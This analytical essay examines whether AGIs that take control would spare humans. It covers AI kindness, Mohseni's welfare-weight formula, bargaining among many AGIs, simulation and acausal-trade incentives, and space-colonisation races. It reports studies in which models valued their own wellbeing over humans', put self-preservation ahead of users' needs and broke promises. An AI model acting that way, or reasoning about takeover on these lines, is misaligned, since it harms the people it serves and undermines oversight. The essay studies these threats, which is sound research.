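Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. He measures an agent's kindness by the fraction of its resources it would spend helping them get what they want. People are slightly kind to cows in this sense, because they kill cows for meat but would not kill them for no reason. Christiano is confident that humanity spends much more than a millionth of its resources on weak agents of one kind or another.

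He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that AIs would be less than a trillionth kind. That is a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and he saw no good reason for such confidence.

A mind with many unrelated preferences also has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an AI has a million preferences, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is kind is

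1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

If that preference had a millionth of the influence over the AI's actions, its share would be far more than a trillionth. But the chances may not be independent, because one training process shapes all of an AI's preferences.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as people needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict one another. He thinks machine learning is very unlikely to repeat these accidents. Christiano replied that a list of ten separate causes makes kindness look less rare, since other minds would have their own causes. AIs, for example, learn by imitating people, many of them kind, and being kind to humans helps an AI do well in training. He conceded that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if its training kept making kindness a serious handicap.

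Soares accepted that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought an AI was unlikely to do it the right way, because "kindness" is so poorly defined. An AI might grant every human's wishes, and only the most careful people would stay alive and well. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

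An AI might also prefer to use the same resources for something else. Soares said he might pay $5 for all fish to have what they want, but not if the $5 could instead help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. An AI could similarly prefer improving humans to giving them what they want.

Christiano answered that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else, and that humans would tell a kind AI they did not want to die. Soares replied that human preferences are not very consistent, so people might agree to each of a long series of changes and reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

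Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected an AI's idea of kindness to change as it reflected, so that it might come to care more about some idealised human-like mind than about the people who exist. Another reader asked why an AI that was a trillionth kind would not also be a trillionth cruel, and enjoy power over others. Christiano agreed that AIs could well care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He was arguing only against the claim that they would be completely indifferent.

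Christiano has the better case on extinction, because an AI that cares at all about what people want can easily find out that they want to live. Soares's objection is stronger on whether people would have good lives. Asking people what they want protects them only if the AI asking does not also influence their answers, and an AGI could be extremely good at persuasion.

### The billionaire and the endangered species

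Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would never miss that sum, but he would refuse to give it to a stranger who asked. Yudkowsky calls the analogy narrow and does not deny that Arnault has done good in the world. He argues only that Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to grant the request. Even if Arnault threw away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could do so only about 2.2 billion times, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

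People do spend money on endangered species, though, even when those species can offer them nothing in return, as most can't. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. If people spent the same fraction of that on rare animals as Earth receives of the Sun's light, they would spend about $50,000 a year, and they clearly spend more. Christiano's figure of one millionth would be a little over $100 million a year for weak agents of every kind.

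Both comparisons are about whether a motive exists. Arnault has no particular interest in the stranger who asks for $77, whereas many people want tigers to exist. If AGIs are interested in humans at all, conservation is the closer comparison.

An AGI that cared somewhat about humans would still not be very reassuring. One reader of the dispute pointed out that people devote far more resources to eating meat, cheese and eggs than to animal rights, so farm animals fare badly despite human kindness. Conservationists protect species more than individual animals, for example by poisoning rats on islands to save seabirds. An AGI with similar attitudes might make sure humanity survived but still treat many people in ways they hated.

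### The weight that Mohseni's model requires

Mohseni considers an AGI that no longer needs humans and has all the bargaining power. If humans get a share *x* of all resources, their welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), as before. The AGI gets the rest, and each unit is worth *κ* to its own goal, where *κ* measures its capability. It gives weight *α* to human welfare and 1 − *α* to its goal, so it tries to maximise

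(1 − *α*)*κ*(1 − *x*) + *α*(1 − e^(−*sx*)).

Suppose it gives humans slightly more. For each extra unit, it loses (1 − *α*)*κ* and gains *αs*e^(−*sx*). The gain falls as humans become better off, and the AGI stops giving when the gain no longer covers the loss. Humans are as well off as before AI when *x* is 1/*s*, and at that point the gain is *αs*/e. The AGI will therefore let them reach their old welfare only if *αs*/e is at least (1 − *α*)*κ*, which means

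*α* ≥ *κ* / (*κ* + *s*/e).

| Productivity of resources in human hands (*s*) | AGI capability (*κ*) | Required weight on human welfare (*α*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.965 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.9996 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.73 |

The required weight depends only on the ratio of *κ* to *s*. If both grow at the same rate, the weight stays constant, at 0.73 if they started equal. The weight approaches 1 if the AGI keeps finding more valuable uses for resources while the share humans need stops shrinking.

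A little less care than the formula requires can leave humans much worse off. When *s* is 10 and *κ* is 100, an AGI with a weight of 0.965 gives humans the 10 per cent of resources they need. At 0.95, it gives them about 6 per cent, enough for three quarters of their previous welfare. Below about 0.91, it gives them nothing voluntarily.

Giving humans more bargaining power would not change this much, because an AGI that does not need humans and has nothing to fear from them will reject any deal that leaves it worse off than keeping everything. In the same example, meeting that condition alone requires the AGI to place a weight above 0.94 on human welfare.

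Training may also teach an AGI to care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Mohseni shows that such an AGI behaves like one that gives actual welfare less weight. If the measure reflects only half of any change in welfare, the required weight in the example rises from 0.965 to 0.982. This assumes that the rest of the measure never changes. The result does not cover the AI that worries Soares, which works hard at something people do not want and could make them worse off by caring more.

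### Why the two sides' numbers differ so much

Christiano's trillionth is a share of resources that an AI sets aside, while Mohseni's *α* is a weight in a single sum. A person who gives a tenth of their income to charity is setting aside a share, and they give it whatever else the money could buy. An AGI that maximises a single sum instead puts each unit of energy wherever it adds most to the total, so a small weight on human welfare may get humans nothing.

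Christiano suggests that an AI might resemble an economy of many smaller agents, a few of which are kind. If each agent controlled resources in proportion to its influence, the kind ones could spend their trillionth of the resources on humans without the others' consent. Nobody knows whether AGIs will make decisions like this, like Mohseni's AGI, or in some other way.

The two sides also assume differently shaped goals. In the formula above, the last unit of resources is worth as much to the AGI as the first. If its goal is instead worth *κ*(1 − e^(−40*y*)), where *y* is its share of resources, the AGI gets half of the maximum possible value from less than 2 per cent of resources. With *s* at 10 and *κ* at 100 as before, it then needs to give humans a weight of only about a quarter of a trillionth to leave them their 10 per cent, so Mohseni's method gives an answer below Christiano's figure.

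But if the same AGI also has one insatiable desire for resources, worth just 1 per unit compared with the 100 it gets from its main goal, the required weight rises to 0.21. Yudkowsky expects AIs to have such a desire. He thinks training could give an AI a hundred different wants, and that at least one of them would probably always benefit from a little more energy.

Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals is that resources keep gaining value for the AGI relative to what humans need. Mohseni accepts that this could be false, and in one test ran the same 16,384 combinations of parameters with and without it. About 42 per cent of the combinations required a weight of at least 0.9 when the value of the AGI's goal grew with its capability, and none required a weight that high when it did not grow.

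The amount of resources humans need can matter as much as what the AGI wants. If people could regain their old standard of living with a trillionth of all resources, *s* would be a trillion. An AGI that wanted more resources without limit, but had a *κ* of only 1, would need to place a weight of about three trillionths on humans. If *κ* also rose to a trillion, the required weight would return to 0.73. Needing few resources therefore helps humans a great deal if the AGI's desire for resources does not grow to match.

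Competition makes limited goals less reassuring. An AGI that wants only a small, comfortable territory may still want every available resource to defend it if its rivals are arming.

### When any of several AGIs could pay

If there are many AGIs, humans might need only some of them to care. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If a single AGI wins control of everything, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. But in a large population of AGIs, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates.

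In a 2025 reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that if the AGIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones will obtain resources roughly in proportion to their numbers. Humans will then survive with about that share. Most people would prefer a guaranteed tenth of all resources to a one-in-ten chance of having everything.

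The argument works best if AGIs turn out aligned or misaligned independently. If each of ten AGIs independently had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one was. Ten copies of the same model would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, so the chance would still be about 10 per cent.

Mohseni argues that one well-aligned AGI could not be enough, and takes Cappelen and colleagues to suggest that it could. Among AGIs that care about humans, helping humans is a public good, like a street lamp that lights the road for every household, including those that didn't pay for it. Each AGI wants humans to do well, but would rather another AGI provided the resources.

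Suppose two AGIs each control half of all resources, with *s* at 10 and *κ* at 100. One gives human welfare a weight of 0.98 and would like humans to have about 16 per cent of all resources. The other gives it a weight of 0.95 and would be content with about 6 per cent. The more caring AGI provides the full 16 per cent, which is nearly a third of what it has. That is already more than the other AGI would have provided, so the other gives nothing.

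Next year the less caring AGI has more to invest. If AGIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the more caring one falls steadily behind. By the time their combined resources have doubled four times, the more caring AGI is giving away everything it produces. Before the fifth doubling, the human share drops below the 10 per cent humans need, and it eventually settles at about 6 per cent. Mohseni proves more generally that if even one AGI with resources cares no more than the formula requires of an AGI on its own, the human share will in time fall to the level that just matches life before AI, or lower.

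However, "in time" could mean a very long time. Suppose humans need only a thousandth of all resources, and a single AGI with a tenth of the total provides everything they need. Under the same growth rule, it could keep supporting them for about 150 doublings. Growing from humanity's present energy use to all the starlight in the reachable universe would take only about 120 doublings, even if every star there were as bright as the Sun. Growth would therefore have to stop while the AGI was still able to support humans. Mohseni's result is a serious objection when humans need a large share of resources, as they would early on, but a weak one when they need very little.

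Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the hope that a few aligned AGIs will be enough. The AGIs may fight instead of bargaining, a misaligned AGI may find it easy to destroy humanity despite its aligned rivals, and alignment may make AGIs less capable and so worse at bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect humans to need a critical mass of aligned AGIs, and warn that a long war among AGIs could kill humans as bystanders. They still tentatively judge many AGIs to be safer than one, whereas Cappelen and colleagues find it difficult to say which would be better for humans.

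Mohseni assumes that each AGI decides separately how much to give. An enforceable agreement to share the cost would change the result dramatically. Each AGI in a group of *n* would then pay only its part of the cost, but would value the whole improvement in human welfare. If all of them cared equally, the required weight would fall to

*κ* / (*κ* + *ns*/e).

With *s* at 10 and *κ* at 100, ten AGIs would each need a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.965, and a thousand would each need less than 0.03. A thousand mildly caring AGIs could therefore preserve humans together even though none of them would do so alone. They would still need a way to stop one another from cheating.

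### What tests of language models have found

Researchers have begun to measure how language models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models a long series of choices between two described outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries. From the choices, they estimated how much each model valued *N* units of a good, using the curve

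*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each good. Comparing two curves gives an exchange rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Asked directly, the same model might deny having such preferences.

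Of these, the comparison between the model's wellbeing and a person's is closest to Mohseni's *α*, but it comes from imaginary choices in which the model gave up nothing. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar values, possibly because the models learn from overlapping data. If this continues, AGIs from rival companies might well share the same faults, and a large population of them would be less likely to include a minority that cares about humans.

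These exchange rates are not very stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put similar choices to five models but embedded them in different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Over more than 1.2 million decisions, the broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47 from one task to another. That would turn ten lives for one into about four for one, or about 25 for one. Choices about harm, fairness between groups and the model's own survival were among the most sensitive to the task.

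An AI's measured preferences also depend on how it is questioned. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might affect the models themselves, including shutdown and loss of memory. Hung used five methods, among them simple choices and direct questions about how much of one thing the model would trade for another. The method accounted for 87.6 per cent of the variation that distinguished one model from another. Hung estimated that a reliable profile of a model's preferences would take about 38 different methods. Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Hung did not ask about human lives, but the results are a good reason to distrust any figure for an AI's care that comes from one kind of question.

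Experiments on behaviour avoid some of these problems. In *SurvAIval* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave AI agents 142 scenarios in which a simulated user left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own mistakes or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents put their own preservation ahead of what the user needed in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The rate was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both made by Google, so it can vary widely between one company's models. Some agents promised to take a step and never took it.

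Other researchers have tested whether models would harm people to save themselves. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) used 570 simulations, and *Survive at All Costs* (2026) built 1,000 test cases in which models come under pressure to survive. All three projects study AIs whose existence or freedom is at stake. An AGI with nothing to fear from humans would instead choose between leaving them their land and having slightly more for itself.

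## Reasons that come from stronger successors, aliens and simulators

An AGI that neither needs humans nor cares about them might still worry about something stronger than itself, such as a later AGI, an alien civilisation, or whoever runs the simulation it may be living in. If any of these would treat the AGI better for having spared humans, it has a selfish reason to spare them. The case for such motives is purely theoretical.

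### Expecting a stronger AGI

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) paraphrases as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the idea wonderful, but most of his friends did not believe it because they could not see what anyone would gain by following it. In proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), the researcher Alexey Turchin compares a similar rule to parents caring for their children, who later care for children of their own. A closer comparison might be adults who look after their ageing parents partly in the hope that their own children will see this and later do the same for them.

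The rule gives an AGI a selfish reason to spare humans only if three conditions hold. The AGI must be unsure that it will stay the strongest. A later AGI must be able to find out how it treated humans, and must act on what it finds. And the protection must be worth more to the AGI than what it gives up by sparing humans.

Let *q* be the chance that a stronger AGI overtakes it, and *v* the fraction of its resources it would keep if the stronger one spared it. The stronger AGI will spare it with probability *p*₁ if it spared humans and *p*₀ if it did not. Sparing humans at a cost *c* then pays if

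*qv*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*.

If *q* is a half, *v* is a hundredth and the AGI gives up only Earth's share of sunlight, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the two probabilities need to differ by only about 1 in 11 million. The early delay is much harder to justify. If output doubles every month during a race, an AGI that pauses for a month loses a third of its share. With *q* still a half, its treatment of humans would then have to change the chance of mercy by at least 67 percentage points, even if a merciful successor let it keep everything.

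The argument needs a reason for the successor to base its choice on how its predecessor treated humans. The successor might do so because it expects a still stronger AGI to check its own record. *Golden rule and AGI* argues that among sufficiently intelligent beings the Golden Rule is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it alone. That is possible, but destroying weaker beings can also be an equilibrium. If every AGI expects its successor to destroy it whatever it does, none of them gains by sparing anyone, however intelligent they are.

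The rule can also fail by backward induction. An AGI that knows nobody will ever overtake it has no reason to follow the rule. If its predecessor foresees this, the predecessor has no reason to follow it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier AGI, back to those that deal with humans. The incentive lasts only while each AGI sees a real chance that a stronger one will come, and that chance should shrink as technology approaches its physical limits.

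An AGI's decision to spare humans might instead be evidence that its successors will show mercy, without causing them to. Someone who tips in a restaurant they will never visit again learns a little about how people like them behave, but the tip doesn't make anyone else leave one. Likewise, an AGI built much like its successors could treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, though this evidence is worth less if the AGI can examine their designs directly. A successor could still spare every outdated AGI but not humans, since the distinction between biological and artificial beings is a convenient place to draw the line, as it is in property law.

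An AGI with competitors is less sure of its rank and has more witnesses, so it has more reason to want such a rule. But competition also makes the delay a serious disadvantage, and the rule alone is probably too weak a motive for an AGI to accept it.

### Suspecting a simulation

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces another motive to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. The idea also appears in the book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". In Matolcsi's version, humans somewhere build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe. They run many convincing simulations of societies on the verge of AGI and watch what each simulated AI does after it takes over.

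An AI passes the simulators' test if it stops other dangerous AIs, leaves humans free on Earth and binds itself never to harm them. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators give an AI that passes ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on. An AGI in the real world can't tell that it isn't one of the simulated ones. If it thinks it probably is, it has good reason to give up Earth in exchange for probably getting ten planets.

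The AGI need not think a simulation likely. *Alignment by default* points out that because sparing humans costs so little, a very small probability is enough. Let the Sun's whole output be worth 1 to the AGI, so that leaving Earth its sunlight costs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If simulators who favour humans would reward it with something worth a thousandth, and the probability that it is in their simulation is *p*, sparing humans pays when

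*p* × 10⁻³ > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which means *p* must be above about one in 2.2 million. At one in 100,000, the expected reward is 22 times the cost.

But some simulators might reward the AGI for killing humans, perhaps because they want the most ruthless AI, as a games company might when choosing a computer opponent. If the AGI puts the probability of such simulators at *p*′, and the reward is the same as for sparing humans, its expected gain from sparing them is (*p* − *p*′) × 10⁻³. With *p* at 10 in a million and *p*′ at 9.8 in a million, the gain is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than half of what the AGI gives up by sparing humans. With *p*′ at 11 in a million, the AGI would do better to kill humans even if it gave up nothing by sparing them.

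Matolcsi quotes a similar objection from Soares, who sees "no particular reason" to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that descendants of people on Earth are the most likely to simulate Earth as it was just before AGI, and that written promises like his own are evidence of what they would reward. This is a fair reason to think *p* is larger than *p*′, though nobody knows by how much.

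Simulators might have other wishes. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes testing whether strong agents protect weak ones in general. In reply, Matolcsi asked how an AI would know that its simulators favour humans rather than octopuses or even rocks. The proposal's author answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since the universe has room for them all. Matolcsi doubted there would be room if the AI also had to consider agents that do not exist yet.

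One reader of Matolcsi's post suggested that an AGI that had wiped out humanity could also simulate many young AGIs and let them pursue their goals undisturbed. If AGIs win much more often than humans do, they have the resources to run many more simulations. Matolcsi replied that the reward takes up most of the resources. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AGI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one planet to gain another.

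It is uncertain whether humans would keep their side of the bargain. Wei Dai, who works on decision theory, objected that people today cannot bind their distant future selves, just as a child cannot bind their adult self by vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well honour the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune.

Matolcsi's test also assumes an AI strong enough to suppress all its rivals. On balance, competition probably weakens the motive to preserve humans. *The Simulation Gambit* argues that competition strengthens it, because any AGI that suggests attacking humans together might be a decoy planted by the simulators. That would discourage conspiracies, but an AGI can also attack alone. If each of ten AGIs independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting the simulation argument, the chance that all ten accepted it would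 be only 35 per cent, and those that did would have to restrain any that did not. Matolcsi also concedes that an AI rushing to take over before its rivals might kill a great many people, because it would care more about winning than about losing part of a reward.

### Aliens as an audience

Alien civilisations could be expanding towards Earth even though we see no sign of them. In a model by Hanson and colleagues, some civilisations expand rapidly but are so rare and young that their light has not reached Earth yet. An AGI that expected to meet one in a few hundred million years would not know how strong that civilisation was or how it expected others to behave.

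Keeping its creators alive would then be a hedge, because it would show that the AGI can restrain itself, plan far ahead and tolerate weaker beings, which matter to a potential partner. Killing them cannot be undone, and it might lead the aliens to attack or refuse to trade. The aliens might also have an AGI of their own that protects its creators and punishes AGIs that don't protect theirs. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023), an open letter to a future AI, makes much of this case. It adds that humans may be useful in ways the AI cannot yet foresee, perhaps as ambassadors to biological aliens. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes asking the aliens in advance to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well, and promising that humans will do the same for AIs the aliens create.

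The possibility that humans will be useful later protects them only weakly. One reader replied to Miller and colleagues in the role of an AI that cares nothing for humans. This AI would keep humans until it had worked out its best strategy, but it warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long".

Sparing humans takes few resources, which makes it an attractive hedge but a poor signal of honesty. If good relations with aliens are worth 1 per cent of an AGI's resources, a treacherous AGI will give up a two-billionth of its resources to secure them as readily as an honest one. To stand out, an AGI would have to be much more generous, or to have spared humans early, when a delay could have made it lose the race.

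Aliens may also give little weight to how an AGI treats humans, just as Australia remains a close partner of Japan despite objecting to Japanese whaling. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs might inspect each other's minds, in which case the aliens wouldn't need humans as evidence of the AGI's character. But an AGI might reasonably refuse inspection, because opening its mind to a stranger of unknown strength could expose its weaknesses, and a stronger alien might fake what it showed in return. Preserved humans are evidence that the AGI can offer without that risk. The aliens would still have to check that the humans were actually well and had not been altered to look happy. If faking human wellbeing is easier than providing it, the AGI has little reason to provide it.

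Expanding aliens also increase the resources an AGI would lose by waiting, because they claim regions it could have reached first. Matolcsi estimates that if the nearest aliens are 100 million light years away, a year's delay could lose up to one part in 100 million of the reachable resources. That is about fifty times the loss from receding galaxies alone.

Competition both strengthens and weakens these reasons to preserve humans. It strengthens them because rival AGIs are present from the start and can also judge an AGI by how it treats humans. It weakens them because aliens who later meet several AGIs from Earth might not be able to tell which of them killed the humans. An AGI that spared humans would then make the whole sacrifice itself but share its reputation with the rest.

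### Bargaining without contact

An AGI might still bargain, in a sense, with civilisations too far away ever to meet. As an analogy, two identical twins sit in separate rooms, and neither will ever learn what the other did. Each can pay $1 to have $10 sent to the other. If both pay, each ends up $9 ahead.

Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. Paying does not cause the other twin to pay, so the theory recommends keeping the dollar. Evidential decision theory also counts what an action indicates about the world. If the twins choose alike 95 per cent of the time, a twin who pays can expect 0.95 × $10 − $1 = $8.50, and one who does not can expect 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, so this theory recommends paying. Functional decision theory also recommends paying, because both twins run the same decision procedure and each should make the choice that is best if the procedure makes it in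 both rooms. Updateless decision theory, which is closely related, recommends following the policy that looked best before the agent learned which situation it was in.

Agents with different goals could make a similar exchange, known as acausal trade. For example, an AGI that wants paperclips spares its humans, and a distant civilisation that wants creatures like humans to survive makes some paperclips. The two have no contact. Each works out what the other would do, and would not do its own part if it predicted that the other would cheat. The trade depends on this condition because the AGI isn't acting out of generosity, and would not spare the humans in return for paperclips it expected the civilisation to make anyway.

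A causal reasoner would ignore such distant partners, but it could still respond to simulators or aliens that might reward it directly. An evidential reasoner might see sparing humans as a sign that other civilisations will be kind, or it might see killing them as a sign that it is the ruthless kind of AGI that survives. Functional and updateless decision theories give the strongest reason to spare humans, but only if some agent is offering a reward for it.

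Other humans are the most obvious candidates to reward an AI for preserving humans. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality keeps splitting into branches, and humans may have aligned their AI in some of them. In an earlier comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares objected that believing humans have a 20 per cent chance of success is not the same as believing they succeed in 20 per cent of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed. If success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the successful branches have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². That is roughly one star's share of all the stars within reach, so even if humans in those branches gave everything they had, they could barely secure a single star for humans in the others.

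Matolcsi replied that the civilisations making such offers could include ones that split off much earlier, perhaps 200 years ago, and so had better prospects. Soares thought these would also have far more doomed populations to rescue, and compared the arrangement to an insurance pool with high premiums. After a private discussion, Soares conceded that AIs should accept offers from simulators whose simulations are convincing enough, but he still thought the idea amounted to "maybe we'll get sold to aliens".

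Yudkowsky argues that being rich gives an AGI no motive to spare humans. An outside buyer could supply one, but the buyer would need a reason to spend its resources on humans rather than on anything else. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that many aliens would miss humans in particular if a trillion other happy beings existed elsewhere. The reader guessed that there was about a 1 per cent chance that deals with humans in other branches would motivate an AI to keep people alive, and a 5 to 10 per cent chance that aliens would. Greenblatt is far more hopeful and guesses that there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs have at least a slight motive, from either their own care or someone else's payment, and about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is sufficient.

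With several AGIs, there is a better chance that at least one will respond to distant buyers who would pay for human survival. But that AGI must also be strong enough to protect humans from the others, and payment in another galaxy, such as paperclips made there, won't help it build factories or defences here. If earning that payment makes it fall behind its rivals, it may lose the power to keep humans safe.

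### Living people or a record

An AGI that expects to meet aliens in 100 million years has a reason to have humans then, but not to keep them alive until then. It could scan everyone, store the scans, let the originals die and recreate humans later. Storing only a genetic record would be easier still. Miller and colleagues warn that the aliens may be able to tell recreated humans from survivors, perhaps because they have received old radio signals from Earth. An AGI could not catch up with signals that have already left, but the signals would be extremely faint by the time they reached the aliens.

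Simulators could insist that an AGI keep people alive. Matolcsi proposes that they give an AI ten planets for leaving humans alone, minus a deduction for any it kills, but only two for keeping some humans alive and free or for running everyone as software. The eight extra planets would not make up for the three galaxies lost in a year's delay, so he suggests that if an AI cares about the delay, the simulators give it much more than it expects to lose. An AGI would have to guess that the simulators had thought to offer this larger reward.

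A rule among successive AGIs might protect living people least of all. If an AGI would be content for a stronger one to store its files and run them again later, it could fully comply with the Meta-Golden Rule by doing the same to humans.

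## Whether AGIs that care for humans can keep pace with those that do not

An AGI that cares for humans may end up too weak to protect them if sparing them makes it grow more slowly than AGIs that do not care. The risk depends on how much growth it gives up and whether caring about humans weakens it in other ways. The evidence is theoretical and consists mostly of simple models and some physics.

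### Copying a rival's strategy

The optimistic view relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy and so need not fall behind. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. Each group should then end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans as a whole would keep their 99 per cent.

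The same reasoning applies to competing AGIs. Suppose one wants to protect humans and another wants paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences first. The caring AGI can build whatever its rival builds, invest just as much, and spend its wealth on humans once growth has slowed. But this only preserves the share of resources that caring AGIs start with, so if they start with a twentieth, they end with a twentieth.

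An AGI that wants paperclips could wait a billion years to make its first one, but an AGI that wants living humans also has to keep them supplied with air, food and warmth throughout the race, unless it is content to store a record of them and rebuild them later. Spending resources early can be a serious handicap. In an example from Christiano, the unaligned AI spends all its resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI might then end up with 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent.

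Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail and considers the most important to be the difficulty of aligning AI at all. The other ten would apply even to AGIs that sincerely cared about humans.

### A race to the edge of the reachable universe

A race to settle space would be a severe test of the assumption, because it could last for billions of years. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson modelled colonists who land at a star, build industry and launch new probes. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. After enough generations, only descendants of the fastest colonists remain at the front.

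Suppose a colony has resources *R*, each probe costs *C*, and one probe in *A* survives the journey. On average, the colony then founds

*R* / *CA*

new colonies. If this number were above one, the colonists could fly faster, lose more probes and still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead of everyone else. At the front it therefore falls to exactly one. If a star's resources pay for a million probes, the colonists will take such risks that they lose 999,999 of them, and they will have nothing left for any other purpose. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

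In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that colonists with better values could keep up. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians should expand almost as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

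The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry instructions to do this, but these weigh almost nothing. Any probe that can rebuild an industry from raw materials already needs an AI, star maps and a vast technical library. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might increase the data by one part in a billion. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass compared with its engines, fuel and machinery, so the probe might be only a trillionth slower. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days. Chance differences in the distances between stars, or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

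In an infinite universe that did not expand, even this penalty would be decisive, because after a trillion trillion light years the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and could surround the Eudaimonians. But the universe is expanding, and nothing that leaves Earth today can get beyond Ord's limit of about 16.5 billion light years. On Shulman's figures, the Eudaimonians could therefore never fall more than about six days behind.

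Hanson replied that the plan could work if the Eudaimonians were patient enough, but that it required "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. For the plan to work, the probes' goals must also survive billions of years of copying, which Shulman expected error correction to achieve.

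Hanson had already made part of the case for Shulman's side in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). Hanson argues that colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally leave a few settlers behind, because competition selects against this "only weakly". The settlers can then fill the region at their own pace. He assumes that defending even a moderately developed colony takes far fewer resources than invading it. The character of the regions behind the frontier would therefore depend on who chose to stay there.

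Humans on Earth would be at the starting point of such a race, far behind the front. An AGI's probes would not need to carry humans, and the AGI could leave part of itself at home to guard the humans there. But other AGIs in the solar system might want to use everything in it to help their own probes. Shulman expected Locusts behind the front to do this, for example by taking apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a tiny chance of catching up.

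Launching probes may not require anything so drastic. Armstrong and Sandberg allow six hours of the Sun's output for the launch, which is as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight in about 1.5 million years. Taking Earth's sunlight as well would therefore hardly bring the launch forward.

### What 1 per cent of growth is worth

A simple calculation shows how much an AGI loses if it gives up some of its growth all the way through the race. Suppose it and a rival start out equal, and sparing humans slows its growth by a fraction *x*. When the rival has doubled *N* times, the AGI has doubled only *N*(1 − *x*) times. Its size relative to the rival is

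2^(*N*(1 − *x*)) / 2^*N* = 2^(−*Nx*).

Humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the full output of the Sun. *What are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours* reports that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars as bright as the Sun, matching their combined output would take about 113 doublings from the present level. This number depends little on the star count. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, about five times as many, which would add only two doublings.

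| Growth given up | Size relative to rival after 44 doublings | Size relative to rival after 113 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Earth's share of sunlight) | Smaller by one part in 73 million | Smaller by one part in 28 million |
| 0.1% | 97% | 92% |
| 1% | 74% | 46% |
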